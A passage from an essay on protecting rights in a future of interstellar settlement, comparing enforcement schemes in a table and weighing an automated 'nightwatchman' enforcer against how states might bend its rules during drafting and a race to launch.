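| Staged release | Likely, if grantors favour their allies | Held by whoever controls the next release | Kept until the last release | Grantors could invent abuses to keep resources |
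| Inalienable shares | Less likely, because breaches are easier to recognise | Could shape the original rule | Not addressed | Little scope |
| Mutual inspection | Likely, because friends may overlook abuse | A strong holder could expel inspectors | Lost if inspectors cannot get in | A false accusation could justify an attack |
| Payment | Buyers choose whom to help | The holder can refuse | Lasts as long as he wants the money | Little scope |
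| World government | Depends on its courts and politics | Could abolish formal vetoes | Weakens with distance | A serious danger, because it defines abuse and commands force |

Automation looks most useful against indifference like that of foreign governments during the Rwandan genocide. An automated nightwatchman would not risk soldiers' lives or depend on voters staying interested, as northern voters failed to do after the American Civil War. It would also be in place before any abuse began, so killers could not speed up the killing before outsiders arrived.

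The enforcer could also keep the leverage that outsiders usually lose. Leopold needed recognition only once, but the holder of a share would live beside a stronger enforcer for as long as the enforcer worked. Because it could stop the holder without a war, the argument that rescue does more harm than good would be much weaker. Outsiders have left many tyrants in power because of that argument, though this has also spared some of the tyrants' subjects from harm.

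States would block rescues when the nightwatchman's rules were drafted, rather than when people needed rescuing. A permanent member of the Security Council has to cast its veto in public each time, but a state would need to get an exception into the nightwatchman's rules only once, perhaps in technical language that few people understood. The exception would then apply in every star system.

Pretexts for intervention might also move from enforcement to the writing of the rules. A nightwatchman that could not exceed its rules would not invent a massacre to justify taking a galaxy. But the people writing those rules could define slavery or torture to include their rivals' customs and exclude their own, much as European governments once wrote a standard of civilisation that only they could meet.

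Some of the selectivity would also move from enforcing the rules to drafting them. This would be an improvement if negotiators had to agree on the rules before they knew which shares they would get or what they would want to do there. Someone who might end up under another person's rule has reason to want strong protection. But the powerful would know they were unlikely to be in that position, and most of the digital minds at risk would not exist yet.

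Drafting good rules would take time, and a race for the stars would leave very little. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with whoever launched first, so the first group able to launch could refuse to wait unless everyone else accepted the exceptions it wanted. Delaying launches would therefore be most valuable for protecting the negotiations, and the delay would have to begin before anyone was ready to launch.
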